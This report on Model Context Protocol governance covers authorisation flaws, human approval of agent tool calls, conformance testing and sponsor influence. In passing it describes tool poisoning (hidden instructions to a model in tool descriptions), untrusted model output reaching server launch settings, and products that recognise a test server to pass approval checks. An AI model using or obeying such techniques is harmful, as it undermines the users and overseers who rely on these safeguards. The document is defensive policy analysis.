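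5. Decision. The core maintainers accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments. Either lead maintainer can veto it.
6. Text and test. The author writes the wording for the specification and finishes the reference implementation. If the rule changes how programs visibly behave towards each other, someone also has to write a conformance test, and the implementation has to pass it.
7. Release. The rule goes into the next dated version of MCP. The official software kits don't have to support it before the proposal becomes final.

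An outsider can start this process but can't vote until they become a voting member of a working group. To do that, they must participate regularly for three months, make useful contributions and be nominated. The group's leader can close a proposal that doesn't fit the project's roadmap, but its author can appeal to the core maintainers.

The core maintainers judge a proposal on its prototype, its benefit to the MCP ecosystem, its community support, and its fit with the roadmap and design principles. Authors have to describe any security implications, but protecting people outside the ecosystem isn't a criterion. So someone proposing a record of human approval might do better to argue that it helps companies settle disputes with customers over what an agent did.

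Successful proposals to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have taken from a few months to more than a year. One that changed how servers deal with unfamiliar applications was made in July 2025 and included in the release that November. The redesign that made MCP stateless took from June 2025 to July 2026. In November 2026, the MCP index listed 46 proposals, all accepted or final, so it doesn't show how many others failed. None of the 46 has a title about approving tool calls.

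### Requirement levels in practice

A developer can still claim to follow the specification after ignoring a SHOULD, but not after ignoring a MUST. For each new rule with a conformance test, the author has to list every MUST and SHOULD, leaving out any MAY, and link each to a specific check or explain why there isn't one.

The guidelines exempt rules that have no observable effect on the protocol. This is a problem for human approval because the server can't detect whether the application showed a prompt. A rule that only requires the application to ask the user would probably be exempt, even as a MUST. If the rule requires the server to act, such as by refusing a call that arrives without an approval, a test program can check it.

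A requirement marked MUST can also depend on a recommendation marked SHOULD. The July 2026 release added a protection against an attack that confuses an application about which login service it is using. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the application MUST check the service's identifier if the reply contains one, but the service only SHOULD include it. If the service leaves it out, the application can't perform the check, even though neither has violated a MUST.

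### Core text or extension

An extension is an optional addition to MCP with its own version number. The July 2026 release gave extensions a formal framework. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* presents this framework as a way to add capabilities without enlarging the core. Applications and servers declare which extensions they support, and a product that supports none can still follow MCP.

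This works well for a feature such as long-running tasks, which the maintainers moved from the core to an extension in the same release, because companies that want the feature can adopt it. It works less well for a safeguard, because the developers whose agents most need an approval check may have the least interest in adding one. A server could require the extension, but it would then have to reject every application that lacks it.

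The guidelines nevertheless advise authors to try an idea as an extension first. Authors can then find out whether a safeguard works, and a badly designed one does less damage if few products use it. An accepted proposal gives an extension "Beta" status, and a second proposal can make it "Stable". The extension remains optional at both stages.

Including a feature in the core doesn't guarantee that applications will use it either. MCP's core includes elicitation, which lets servers ask the user questions, but an application can leave it out.

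### Authorisation: optional at first

Authorisation is the safeguard with the longest record in MCP. The original version, from November 2024, didn't require internet servers to check who was calling. The March 2025 version added optional authorisation based on OAuth, which lets a user give one program limited access to an account on another service without sharing a password.

OAuth requires the login service to identify the application requesting access. Developers usually register an application by hand with each service it will use. That is impractical when any number of applications may connect to thousands of servers for the first time, so the March version recommended dynamic client registration, in which an application registers itself automatically and gives the login service an address to send the user to after login. This return address matters because the service also sends a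 code there that the application exchanges for access.

Many developers implemented the method badly. Bucknall and colleagues explain that it put too much of the burden on MCP server developers, who often lacked the expertise.

### What Zhou and colleagues tested

The best evidence on how badly comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They looked for servers with two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then contacted each candidate to see whether it responded as an MCP server. They narrowed the sample in stages:

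| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the search engines | 28,715 |
| Live MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Servers using OAuth | 2,428 |
| Servers offering dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Servers suitable for a full test | 119 |

The last step mainly removed duplicates (387), servers behind strict corporate access controls (316) and servers that failed to connect or run properly (207).

Zhou and colleagues connected to each of the 119 servers from the code editor Visual Studio Code and recorded the traffic. Their software checked for missing protections and sent altered requests to see whether the server would accept them. It raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 by hand as real flaws. They did not read or change real users' data.

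All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had one in registration. Some login services let an anonymous caller register any return address, so an attacker who tricked a user into logging in could receive the authorization code. Others accepted the identity of an application that had never registered.

Zhou and colleagues chose only MCP servers that offer dynamic registration, so the 96.6% is not an estimate for all MCP servers. The other 1,310 servers using OAuth didn't advertise dynamic registration, and the corporate servers they couldn't test may be better protected. The figure probably reflects dynamic registration itself as much as careless developers, since its purpose is to register unknown clients automatically.

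Among the 7,973 live servers, 40.55% had no authentication. Most of the unauthenticated servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

Binding rules didn't prevent flaws either. Since March 2025, applications have had to use a one-time secret that ties each login to the program that started it. Yet 85.7% of the tested servers had a flaw in a category that includes failing to require this secret.

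### The replacement and its fallback

The November 2025 version introduced a different method, in which the maker of an application publishes a small file at a web address it controls. That address becomes the application's identity. The login service fetches the file, confirms that it belongs to that web address, and checks that it lists the return address. An attacker can still publish their own file but can't add a false return address to someone else's.

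The Model Context Protocol project's proposal recommended the new method (SHOULD) and changed dynamic registration from recommended (SHOULD) to optional (MAY). The maintainers kept dynamic registration as a fallback because removing it would have cut off login services that supported no other method.

| Version | Dynamic registration | Published identity file |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | SHOULD | Not available |
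| November 2025 | MAY | SHOULD |
| July 2026 | MAY, and deprecated | SHOULD |

When maintainers deprecate a feature, they mark it for removal and advise developers not to start using it. They now give at least twelve months' notice before removal, so dynamic registration should remain in the specification until at least July 2027, more than two years after it was added. Until then, a login service that offers only dynamic registration still complies with the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives applications an order of preference, though: an existing registration, then the published file, then dynamic registration, and finally asking the user for the details.

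The July 2026 version also tightened the rules for how applications handle credentials. An application MUST record which login service issued each credential and MUST NOT use that credential with any other service. This limits what a hostile service can gain by posing as a trusted one.

Another change covers agents that need more access partway through a task. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that an application asking for extra permissions should keep the ones it requested earlier. This saves the user from approving the same access twice, but an agent's permissions can also grow during a long task.

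Many desktop applications receive the login code at an address on the user's own computer, and the published file doesn't stop another program there from posing as the real application. Zhou and colleagues write that the specification "mandates" a warning to the user in this case, but the wording they quote is only a recommendation ("SHOULD"). Some of the servers they tested didn't show the return address.

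Even perfect authorisation would cover only part of what oversight requires. It lets a server check that a user gave an application access to an account, but not whether the user wanted the agent to delete a particular file.

### Human approval of tool calls

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) page on tools states that "a human in the loop" SHOULD, not MUST, be able to refuse a tool call. The company that makes the agent application is responsible for providing this ability. The page also states that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so the application could show a prompt before each call or just have a stop button.

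The page is also unclear about which calls need a prompt. One passage recommends confirmation for "operations" and another for "sensitive operations", which it doesn't define. Servers can label how their tools behave, but applications MUST treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. This rule is sensible because a malicious server could label a dangerous tool as harmless, but it also means that an application can't rely on an untrusted server's labels to decide when to ask for confirmation.

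Since July 2026 it has been easier for a server to ask for confirmation itself, using a mechanism called multi round-trip requests. Supabase, a database company, plans to use it for queries that would delete data. Such a call would work like this:

1. The application sends the call to the server.
2. The server doesn't run the query. It returns a result marked "input required", with a question for the user and a block of data called the request state, in which the server notes what it was doing.
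3. The application shows the question, and the user accepts or declines.
4. The application sends the call again, with the answer and an exact copy of the request state.
5. The server checks both and either runs the query or refuses.

Servers could already request input in the middle of a call, but they had to keep a connection open while they waited. A large service runs on many machines, and the reply might reach one that had no record of the request. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026) says that use of such features was "very low or blocked" for many internet servers because of this complexity. The new design lets any machine handle the reply without an open connection, so the user can take days to decide.

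Roth and McCaffrey argued mainly that the change would make servers cheaper to run. The change also improved oversight, because pausing for a person had been expensive. A new safeguard may get support more easily if it also saves companies money.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* includes some protection against false approvals. If the request state affects what a caller may do, the server MUST be able to detect tampering with it. The server SHOULD also tie the state to a particular user, a short time limit and the details of the original call. Otherwise someone could take the approval for deleting one record and attach it to a request to delete another. The short time limit conflicts somewhat with the aim of letting users answer days later, so a server's developer has to choose between them.

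Two weaknesses remain. A server MUST NOT send a question to an application that hasn't declared support for questions, so when such an application asks to delete data, the server has to refuse or go ahead without asking. Even when an application does support questions, a human may not be the one who answers. In the official kit for Ruby, described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the application's developer registers code to handle questions, and the kit sends the answers automatically. That code could open a dialogue box or accept every request without asking the user.

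The table compares the current wording with two possible versions of a new approval rule, neither of which is an actual SEP.

| Rule | Who carries the duty | How a tester could check it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications SHOULD ask before sensitive calls (current) | Application | By trying each application | Developers can skip it |
| Applications MUST ask before sensitive calls | Application | By trying each application | Someone has to define "sensitive" |
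| Servers MUST ask before deleting data, and refuse if the application doesn't support questions | Server | By sending the server test messages | Agents that run without a user would stop working |

The server rule is the strongest of the three because an application couldn't avoid it by leaving out the feature. The rule would still depend on the application to pass the question to a person. It would also have to accommodate businesses whose agents run overnight, perhaps by letting someone approve a defined set of deletions in advance.

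### Identity and records in the July 2026 version

The July version did less to help identify agents and record their actions. Applications SHOULD now name themselves in every request, but the server has no proof that the name is accurate.

The maintainers deprecated MCP's logging feature and recommended OpenTelemetry as one of the replacements. They also documented how to pass OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers along with a request, so a company can connect an application's records to a server's. This avoids two competing formats, but it leaves MCP dependent on another project's conventions, which omit the content of tool calls by default.

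### The dispute over local servers

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the agent application starts them with a command from its settings. In April 2026, OX Security complained that the official kits run that command without checking it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* lists flaws in ten other products that the company traced to this design.

OX wanted the maintainers to fix the problem in the kits. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists its four proposals:

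- Applications would start only servers described in a published file, called a manifest, and would no longer run arbitrary commands.
- The kits would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before using certain kinds of command.
- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers with a verified identity.

Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change it. It answered the complaint even though MCP had belonged to the Linux Foundation for four months. It argued that the settings are trusted because they specify which program the computer runs, so anyone who can change them already controls what runs. In its view, only the application's developer knows whether a setting came from the computer's owner or from a stranger on the internet, so the developer should check it.

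The project has since written this position into its rules. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can already run code because someone started it, and that companies that want to isolate such servers have to do so themselves.

The security company ARMO defended the design by comparing it with other developer tools. Jupyter, a tool popular with data scientists, has started programs from a settings file since about 2015, and nobody treats that as a critical flaw. Some code editors run a command as soon as the user opens a folder, whereas MCP applications at least ask for approval of each server.

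The comparison is partly fair, but most of those tools predate AI agents, which can read strangers' web pages and also edit files. The security firm Cantina lists a model's output as one way untrusted text can reach the launch settings.

MCP already had one safeguard for this situation. Since November 2025, an application that offers to install a local server has had to show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. But MCP only recommends approval for what the server's tools do after installation. The installation prompt also gives little protection if someone changes the settings later.

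Bucknall and colleagues point out that the manifest proposal would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Each server's author would have had to publish a manifest, and each application's developer would have had to enforce the new rule. A change to the kits would not have protected everyone "instantly", as OX wrote it would, because applications would have received it only when their developers updated. Many servers would also have stopped working until their authors published manifests.

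### The registry's postponed scans

MCP's official registry is a public catalogue of servers. When the project launched a preview in September 2025, it relied on the community to report bad entries and left automatic source-code scanning for later. It also postponed defences against tool poisoning, in which a server's author hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Bucknall and colleagues still described both measures as deferred in October 2026.

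To test how easily a harmful server could get into such catalogues, OX submitted a trial entry to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. OX doesn't say in its summary whether the official registry was one of them, and it advises users to install servers only from official directories. OX sells products that detect the problem it reported, so it gains from publicity about weak defences, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

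A scan at the time of listing would not have caught the unofficial Postmark server, which behaved properly for 15 versions before it began copying emails. The registry would have to scan every new version. Even then, many local servers pass data to outside services for good reasons, and a scanner can't always distinguish the transfers the user wants from those they don't.

### Sound layering or a shift of cost?

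In each of these cases the maintainers left part of the work to somebody else. This has a respectable engineering justification called layering, the principle that each part of a system should do the job it is best placed to do. A protocol can't detect what is on the user's screen or who edited a settings file. A specification that regulated everything an application does would be longer and harder to implement, and it would still depend on developers to follow it.

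The weakness of this argument is that people who are well placed to do a job may not do it. When OX published its findings, it listed only three of the ten affected products as patched. Getting that far had taken more than 30 separate disclosures, whereas a safer default in the kits would have reached every developer who updated them. The maintainers have accepted similar reasoning before, when they replaced a registration method that many server developers couldn't implement safely.

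Leaving a duty to developers makes sense if they have the information, the skill and a reason to carry it out. With dynamic registration, many developers lacked the skill, so the design mostly shifted the burden of security onto them and their users. With local servers, application developers have information that the kits lack, which supports Anthropic's position. But the list of unpatched products suggests that not all of them act on it.

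Human approval is mainly a problem of incentives. The makers of agent applications can add an approval prompt, but frequent prompts annoy their customers, and the damage from a bad tool call may fall on someone else. Users are in an even worse position. Bucknall and colleagues quote the specification's requirement that users "understand all data access and operations", which is unrealistic for someone whose agent makes hundreds of calls a day.

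Compatibility is a better reason to introduce a stricter rule slowly than to reject it. The maintainers accepted breaking changes in July 2026 to make MCP easier to run on a large scale. The twelve-month notice period they adopted in the same release would also suit a safer way of starting local servers. The kits could support manifests alongside the old commands for a year, with a warning, and then require developers to switch the old behaviour on deliberately. Application developers would still decide which settings to trust, but the safer behaviour would be the default.

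## Getting the safeguard used: defaults, free tools and tests

A rule in a specification protects people only if developers build it into their products and users leave it switched on. Many safeguards stall at this stage because two parties have to act. For example, if a server requires confirmation before it deletes data, the agent application has to be able to display the request to someone.

Suppose 30% of applications and 30% of servers support such a safeguard, and each side adopts it independently of the other. The safeguard then protects only 9% of connections (0.3 × 0.3), because both ends must support it.

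| Adoption on each side | Connections protected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 49% |
| 90% | 81% |

Early adopters benefit least from the safeguard. The first server to add it gains nothing because no application can respond to its confirmation request. Even when 30% of applications support the safeguard, a server that requires confirmation would have to refuse deletions from the other 70%, so its developer might reasonably decide to wait.

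Getting every application or every server to support the safeguard would help a lot. If every application supported it and only 30% of servers did, it would protect 30% of connections instead of 9%. For MCP, applications are the obvious place to start because there are far fewer widely used applications than servers.

Assuming independence is a simplification, because large companies may adopt first on both sides, and they handle more of the traffic. For example, if every application adopted a safeguard but only the official MCP servers in Stein's count did, it would cover about 58% of downloads.

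### HTTPS: two decades from standard to default

Web browsers and websites communicate through a protocol called HTTP. Its first published standard, from 1996, had no encryption, so anyone between the user and the website could read or alter a page. Netscape, which made an early browser, was already working on a way to encrypt connections. The IETF adopted Netscape's design, renamed it TLS and published it in 1999. The standard for HTTPS, which is HTTP sent over TLS, followed in 2000.

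The main browsers supported HTTPS early, so only websites had to catch up, an advantage that most two-sided safeguards lack. Websites were still slow to adopt it. Bucknall and colleagues write that for years HTTPS was mostly confined to financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. They quote a study that called the process other site owners faced, buying and installing a certificate, "far too complex even for people with proficient knowledge in the field". Owners who did nothing lost little, since browsers loaded their unencrypted pages as usual.

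In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites didn't support HTTPS at all. These findings come from Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, who surveyed both groups. Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with finally making HTTPS widespread:

- Free certificates. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates automatically, launched in late 2015. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, explain that automation greatly reduced the work of setting up HTTPS and the risk of mistakes. Large hosting companies and makers of web server software built it into their products. By January 2019 the service had issued more than 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, according to *Let's Encrypt*.
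- Browser warnings. Browsers began telling users when a connection was not secure, so a site owner who did nothing now risked losing visitors.
- A government mandate. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. Free certificates and the federal deadline both came before the 2017 survey, so they had not been enough by then. Let's Encrypt made HTTPS cheap, but site owners still needed a reason to adopt it, and the warnings gave them one. Without free certificates, the warnings would have penalised small sites that couldn't afford to comply.

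How widespread HTTPS appeared also depended on what researchers counted. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Savage and Voelker, 2018) found that most of the pages people visited were encrypted, though only a minority of sites, the popular ones, supported HTTPS. An agent safeguard could likewise look widely used if researchers counted tool calls, and much less so if they counted servers.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest an equivalent of each change for agents. Someone could offer free, automated scanning and certification of MCP servers. The official software kits could warn users by default when an agent connects to an uncertified server. Large companies or government agencies could use their procurement rules to require certified servers for critical work. Free certification would probably have to come first, because today a warning about uncertified servers would appear on nearly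 every connection and users would learn to ignore it.

Defaults, free tools and tests can also spread a protection only once it has been defined. Site owners in 2015 had a finished standard to adopt, but Bucknall and colleagues note that MCP's specification still lacks many critical security features.

### IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI

Other internet protocols have had the same trouble. Bucknall and colleagues checked the adoption figures for two of them in October 2026:

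- IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing system, dates from 1998 and serves around 50% of users. It isn't compatible with the older system, so early adopters had to pay to run both.
- DNSSEC lets a computer verify that the internet's directory has given it the right address for a website. It dates from 2005, and adoption is still below 10%. An organisation gains little from it until others use it too.
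- RPKI helps networks check whether another network is entitled to receive traffic for a set of addresses, which makes it harder to divert that traffic. It has only recently reached 50% coverage, and organisational problems slowed it as well.

IPv6 is a weaker comparison than the other two, because its main purpose is to provide more addresses. But all three worked long before they were widely used. Ordinary users get no warning when one of them is missing, so they have no reason to complain to the operator. Much of agent oversight has this problem. Customers can see that an approval prompt is missing, but they usually can't tell that an agent's log is incomplete.

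### C2PA: wide backing, uneven use

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification for labelling photos, videos and other media with their origin. The coalition works within the Joint Development Foundation, an affiliate of the Linux Foundation that helps companies write specifications together. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded it in 2021, and Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon joined later.

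A camera or editing program that follows the specification attaches a signed record of how the file was made and edited. Software can then detect later changes to the record or the content. But the record is useful only if the creator's software adds it, the platform keeps it and the viewer's screen shows it. If each step happened independently 30% of the time, viewers would see the record on 2.7% of files.

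In October 2025, The Washington Post tested the later steps by uploading an AI-made video with a C2PA label to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, with a notice in the video's description. The test used only one video, and the platforms may have changed since. Still, several of them belonged to coalition members, so a sponsor's membership is poor evidence that its products use the safeguard.

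### Kubernetes: pass the test or lose the name

A foundation can require products to pass tests before they use a project's name, as the CNCF does with Kubernetes. Data Center Dynamics' *Certified Kubernetes program sets standards for containers* reports that only certified products may use the programme's logo or combine the Kubernetes name with their own. A company whose product fails the tests can still sell it under a different name.

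According to CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance*, a company gets certified in four steps:

1. It prepares its product to meet the published requirements.
2. It runs a free, open-source test program called Sonobuoy on the product.
3. It submits the results on GitHub and accepts the programme's terms.
4. A reviewer approves the submission.

To stay certified, a company has to offer the latest version of Kubernetes at least once a year. Customers can run the same tests on the product they bought, so they don't have to trust the company or the reviewer. The programme started with 32 certified products and now has more than 90.

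This gives the CNCF real leverage, but only over compatibility. According to the Linux Foundation's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Launches Certified Kubernetes Program*, the certificate shows that Kubernetes's programming interface works as specified. It doesn't show that a product is secure or that anybody supervises what runs on it. Compatibility also appeals to customers, who want to be able to change suppliers. A company might resist a test that forced it to interrupt its users with approval prompts, so the right to use the name would have to be worth more to it than the inconvenience.

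### Kubernetes certification for AI

On 11 November 2025, the foundation launched a second programme for Kubernetes platforms that run AI (CNCF, *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments*, 2025). By March 2026, the number of certified platforms had grown from 18 to 31 (CNCF, 2026).

The AI programme has weaker checks than the original Kubernetes programme. The CNCF's *Kubernetes AI Conformance* describes most submissions as a "structured, reviewable self-assessment". The company fills in a checklist and links to public documents supporting its answers, and the CNCF usually reviews the submission within ten business days. A platform must already have passed the ordinary Kubernetes tests. The AI certificate lasts a year and covers one product in one configuration.

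The foundation planned to introduce automated tests during 2026, including a bot to verify results. In the March announcement, its chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, called the programme "the gold standard for trust". That was premature, since the same announcement listed automated testing as future work. In October, *From Working Group to SIG Architecture* (Muñoz and Goyal, 2026) described the programme's move into the group responsible for Kubernetes's overall design.

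Containment is the only oversight function the programme clearly addresses. CNCF extended the programme to AI agents in March and said that certified platforms would use sandboxes to keep agents within their assigned limits. But the three new requirements it listed cover fast communication between programs, routing requests to models, and splitting a model's work across machines. None of them tests whether an agent can escape. The foundation planned to add stronger sandboxing and data privacy later in the year.

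### What MCP's tests cover

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project released its conformance tests on 23 January 2026 and planned to publish ratings of its official software kits a month later, according to the project's timetable. The test suite acts as the application when testing a server, and as the server when testing an application's connector.

Early tests covered the opening exchange between the two programs, a basic tool call and login. *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses* (Carleton, 2026) reports that the suite also simulates some attacks and checks the newer way for applications to identify themselves.

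Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets out the ratings:

| Tier | Tests passed | New features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Before the new version of MCP comes out |
| 2 | 80% | Within six months |
| 3 | No minimum | No commitment |

A kit can lose its Tier 1 rating if any test fails continuously for four weeks. The ratings could help with approval, because a Tier 1 kit must support elicitation, which lets every developer who uses the kit pass a server's questions to the user.

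Extensions don't count towards any tier, so the ratings don't encourage anyone to adopt a safeguard that enters MCP as an extension, however useful it is. This is another drawback of the advice to try new ideas as extensions first.

The tests don't cover MCP's recommendation that a person be able to refuse a tool call, partly because a server can't see the prompt. Also, under Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs*, failing a SHOULD produces only a warning, and rules that were already final when the testing requirement took effect are exempt from it. Volunteers may contribute tests for older rules, but they would still have to find something in the messages to check.

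The tests cover the part of permissions that depends on logging in correctly. The project doesn't require any security tests beyond those needed for a proposal's own rules. MCP has no requirements for tamper-resistant records, live monitoring or incident reporting, so the suite doesn't test them.

A perfect score also needs careful reading. *Conformance evidence*, a record published with an MCP server written in Elixir, lists 50 selected scenarios for the July 2026 version of MCP. The server passed all 37 that counted towards its score and four of the other 13. The nine it failed involved an optional extension that the server doesn't offer, so leaving them out of the score wasn't improper. But a buyer who saw only "37 out of 37" wouldn't know what the score excluded.

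Passing these tests does not yet earn a product a certificate. Anyone can run the suite on their own software, and the proposal for the ratings suggested badges such as "90% MCP Compliant", an idea that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) applied to software development kits. The first official MCP certification from the Agentic AI Foundation is an exam for people who work with the protocol. An earlier version of the foundation's membership page promised gold members early access to "conformance programs", so it may be planning more. It doesn't appear to have announced anything like Certified Kubernetes for agent applications.

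### What A2A's tests cover

Agent2Agent (A2A) has several testing tools. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a web page that shows developers an agent's raw messages alongside a report on any errors, and a kit that checks whether software written in different programming languages works together. Another compatibility kit, which *a2a elixir* calls the official compliance suite, tests a running agent. A2A's description of an earlier version of this kit separates mandatory from optional requirements and gives four levels of compliance.

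A2A has a feature that would suit an approval test. When an agent needs a credential or a person's approval, it can change the task's status to "authorisation required" and explain why. As Ghumare stresses, an agent must not treat this status as permission to do anything, and a credential given for one interruption may not cover later messages. A tester could check whether the agent waits. But the program that receives the request may also be an agent. That second agent can pass the request on to whoever gave it the task or answer by itself, and the waiting agent may not know whether a person was involved.

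Few companies seem to use the testing tools. Companies advertise an A2A agent by publishing an "agent card", a file that lists the agent's skills and how to log in, at a standard web address. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for cards at 22,341 web addresses belonging to companies that offer programming interfaces. Of these, 20,185 responded, and 65 companies had a card. Lane judged 10 cards fully correct, 14 nearly correct and 41 seriously wrong. Fifteen cards were at an old address where current software doesn't look.

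The true number of correct cards may be higher. Lane counted a field called "supportedInterfaces" as an error, but Ghumare lists it as the correct field in version 1.0. Lane seems to have checked some cards against the older format. If so, the mix-up supports Lane's own explanation that the errors arose because the specification changed quickly and nobody gave companies an automatic way to check whether their cards still worked.

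### A test for human approval

A conformance test for approval would need one part for the application and one for the server. No foundation offers this test, but most of the pieces exist.

For the application, the tester installs the product with its default settings and connects it to a test server. The server offers three tools, which look up a file, delete a file and run a typed command. All the files are dummies. A script stands in for the model and requests the same tool calls every time, so the results don't vary with the model's output. Products that work only with their maker's own model would need the maker's help. The server logs every call, and the tester records the screen.

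| What the script requests | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a file | Ignores the prompt for 30 minutes | The server receives no deletion |
| Delete a file, then try again with a typed command | Refuses each time | The server receives neither call |
| Delete a file | Approves | The server receives one deletion, for the file shown on the screen |
| Delete a different file after that approval | Ignores the prompt | The server receives no second deletion |
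| Delete a file, described as "routine cleanup" | Reads the prompt | The prompt shows the real tool and file name |
| Look up a file | Nothing | The call goes through without a prompt |

The product passes only if it meets every condition on repeated runs. The last row is there to stop a developer from passing with a product that asks about everything.

To test the server, a program acts as an application and requests a deletion. The server should refuse if the application can't show questions. Otherwise it should return a question and wait. The program then tests three ways around the question: sending no answer, sending an altered copy of the server's saved data, and sending an approval meant for another file. The server should reject all three. These server tests could join MCP's existing suite if the maintainers made this behavior a rule, because everything the tests check is visible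 in the messages.

A product could pass both halves and still defeat the purpose. Its first prompt might have a large "always allow" button that leads most customers to switch approval off within a day. A developer could write code that recognises the test server and behaves well only there, although testers could make the server harder to recognise by changing its name and tools. A company could also certify the desktop version of its product and sell a business version that approves requests automatically.

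A badly designed test can make this even easier. The agent-sh rule *MCP-005*, from a third-party tool that checks Model Context Protocol (MCP) software for mistakes, flags tools that lack user consent. Its example of a mistake is a tool for deleting files, and the corrected version adds a "requiresApproval" field to the tool's description. That field isn't in MCP's definition of a tool, so an application can ignore it and delete the file without asking anyone.

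The hardest failure to detect is an approval prompt that appears every time but nobody reads. Testing for it requires people, so researchers could ask volunteers to supervise an agent through 100 requests, five of them plainly harmful, and count how many of the five they refuse. A product whose users refuse four has a better approval step than one whose users refuse one, even if both pass every test in the table. Such a study costs far more than running a script, and the results would vary with the volunteers and the tasks. It might work best as a published score alongside the certificate, repeated whenever the company redesigns its prompt.

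## Checking for capture by sponsors

A conformance test for human approval would cost the makers of agent applications money, and several of those companies help govern MCP. If the maintainers rejected the test, outsiders would need a way to tell whether they were protecting their employers or had found a real flaw in it.

### What would count as capture

Capture occurs when a standard-setting body's decisions serve the companies that fund or staff it at the expense of the people it ought to serve. To show it in a particular case, a critic would have to establish four things:

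- The body made a decision, or kept putting one off.
- A sponsor gained from the outcome.
- Someone the body ought to serve lost by it.
- A workable alternative would have avoided the loss.

A decision that merely suits a sponsor doesn't qualify. Anthropic benefits when MCP connects reliably, but so does everyone else who uses it.

Rules that allow capture, such as the platinum companies' seats and vetoes at the AAIF, show what sponsors could do but not what they have done. Decisions consistent with capture are stronger evidence of it, though each may have an innocent explanation. Decisions that went against sponsors are the best evidence of independence, provided the sponsors lost something that mattered to them.

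It is hard to work out whom the AAIF ought to serve. According to Gamba and colleagues, no public-interest mandate binds its board. They contrast this with the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's most senior technical body, which directs that protocol decisions favour end users when interests conflict. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for web pages, similarly ranks users above the people who write pages or build browsers. Because the AAIF has no such rule to judge its decisions against, its critics have to begin by arguing that users should take priority.

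### What companies give and what they get

Companies usually donate software to serve their own interests. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examined 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation, using the companies' pitches to the foundation, their later blog posts, a questionnaire and interviews. Companies gave up sole control for reasons such as attracting outside contributors, cutting development costs and influencing industry standards. Individual developers inside the companies often championed the donation, so the initiative did not always come from management.

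Some executives have spoken openly about how open source benefits their companies. Osborne quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling Meta's shareholders that wide use of PyTorch had "been very valuable for us", because it helped Meta use outside research. The advice in a leaked Google memo was to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us". Companies also use open source to recruit programmers and undercut a rival's product, according to earlier research that Osborne reviews.

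In return, companies give money, engineers and equipment. Membership dues are the easiest contribution to see, but engineers probably bring more influence, because they write the code and some become maintainers. Equipment can matter too; Google, for example, paid for and managed the systems that built and tested Istio, discussed below. A project that relies on one sponsor's staff or servers may avoid offending that sponsor even if the sponsor never asks for anything.

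Money for security work is harder to classify. If a company pays experts to find and fix flaws, everyone who uses the software is safer, including the company's competitors. But the company may also choose which flaws get attention. An audit of login code would directly help a sponsor's business customers, while a way for strangers to trace an agent would mostly help people who pay the sponsor nothing.

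None of these motives amounts to capture. A company that wants its own approval feature to become the standard is seeking influence, but users could be better off if it succeeded. The motives do suggest which safeguards sponsors will support without pressure.

The word "democratise" can hide capture by sponsors. Osborne cites earlier work that separates four meanings of the word: making AI easier to use, making it easier to develop, sharing the profits and sharing the decisions. Donating MCP to a foundation shared some decisions among companies. It gave no vote to people who are affected by agents but don't build them.

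### PyTorch after Meta let go

PyTorch, the software for building AI models, offers the best evidence of what changes when a company donates a project to a foundation. Meta developed it and handed it to a new Linux Foundation fund in September 2022. The code was already free for anyone to use and remained so, but the move changed who controlled PyTorch's future.

Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, tracked 4,138 people who contributed code between April 2020 and September 2023. They identified each person's employer from email addresses and online profiles, then compared company employees with contributors who had no known company. They treated the six months up to the announcement as a separate transition period because a few companies heard about the plan early.

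Their regression results imply these chances that a given contributor was active in a given month:

| Contributor's employer | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

After the announcement, chip makers' employees became about twice as likely to contribute, a statistically significant rise. For all outside companies together, the chance rose from 11.2% to 15.0%, which wasn't statistically significant. Yue and Nagle report this as an increase of 25.7%, but they divide by the later figure; relative to the earlier one, it is about 35%. Meta's activity dropped sharply from its peak, and the project as a whole gained very little.

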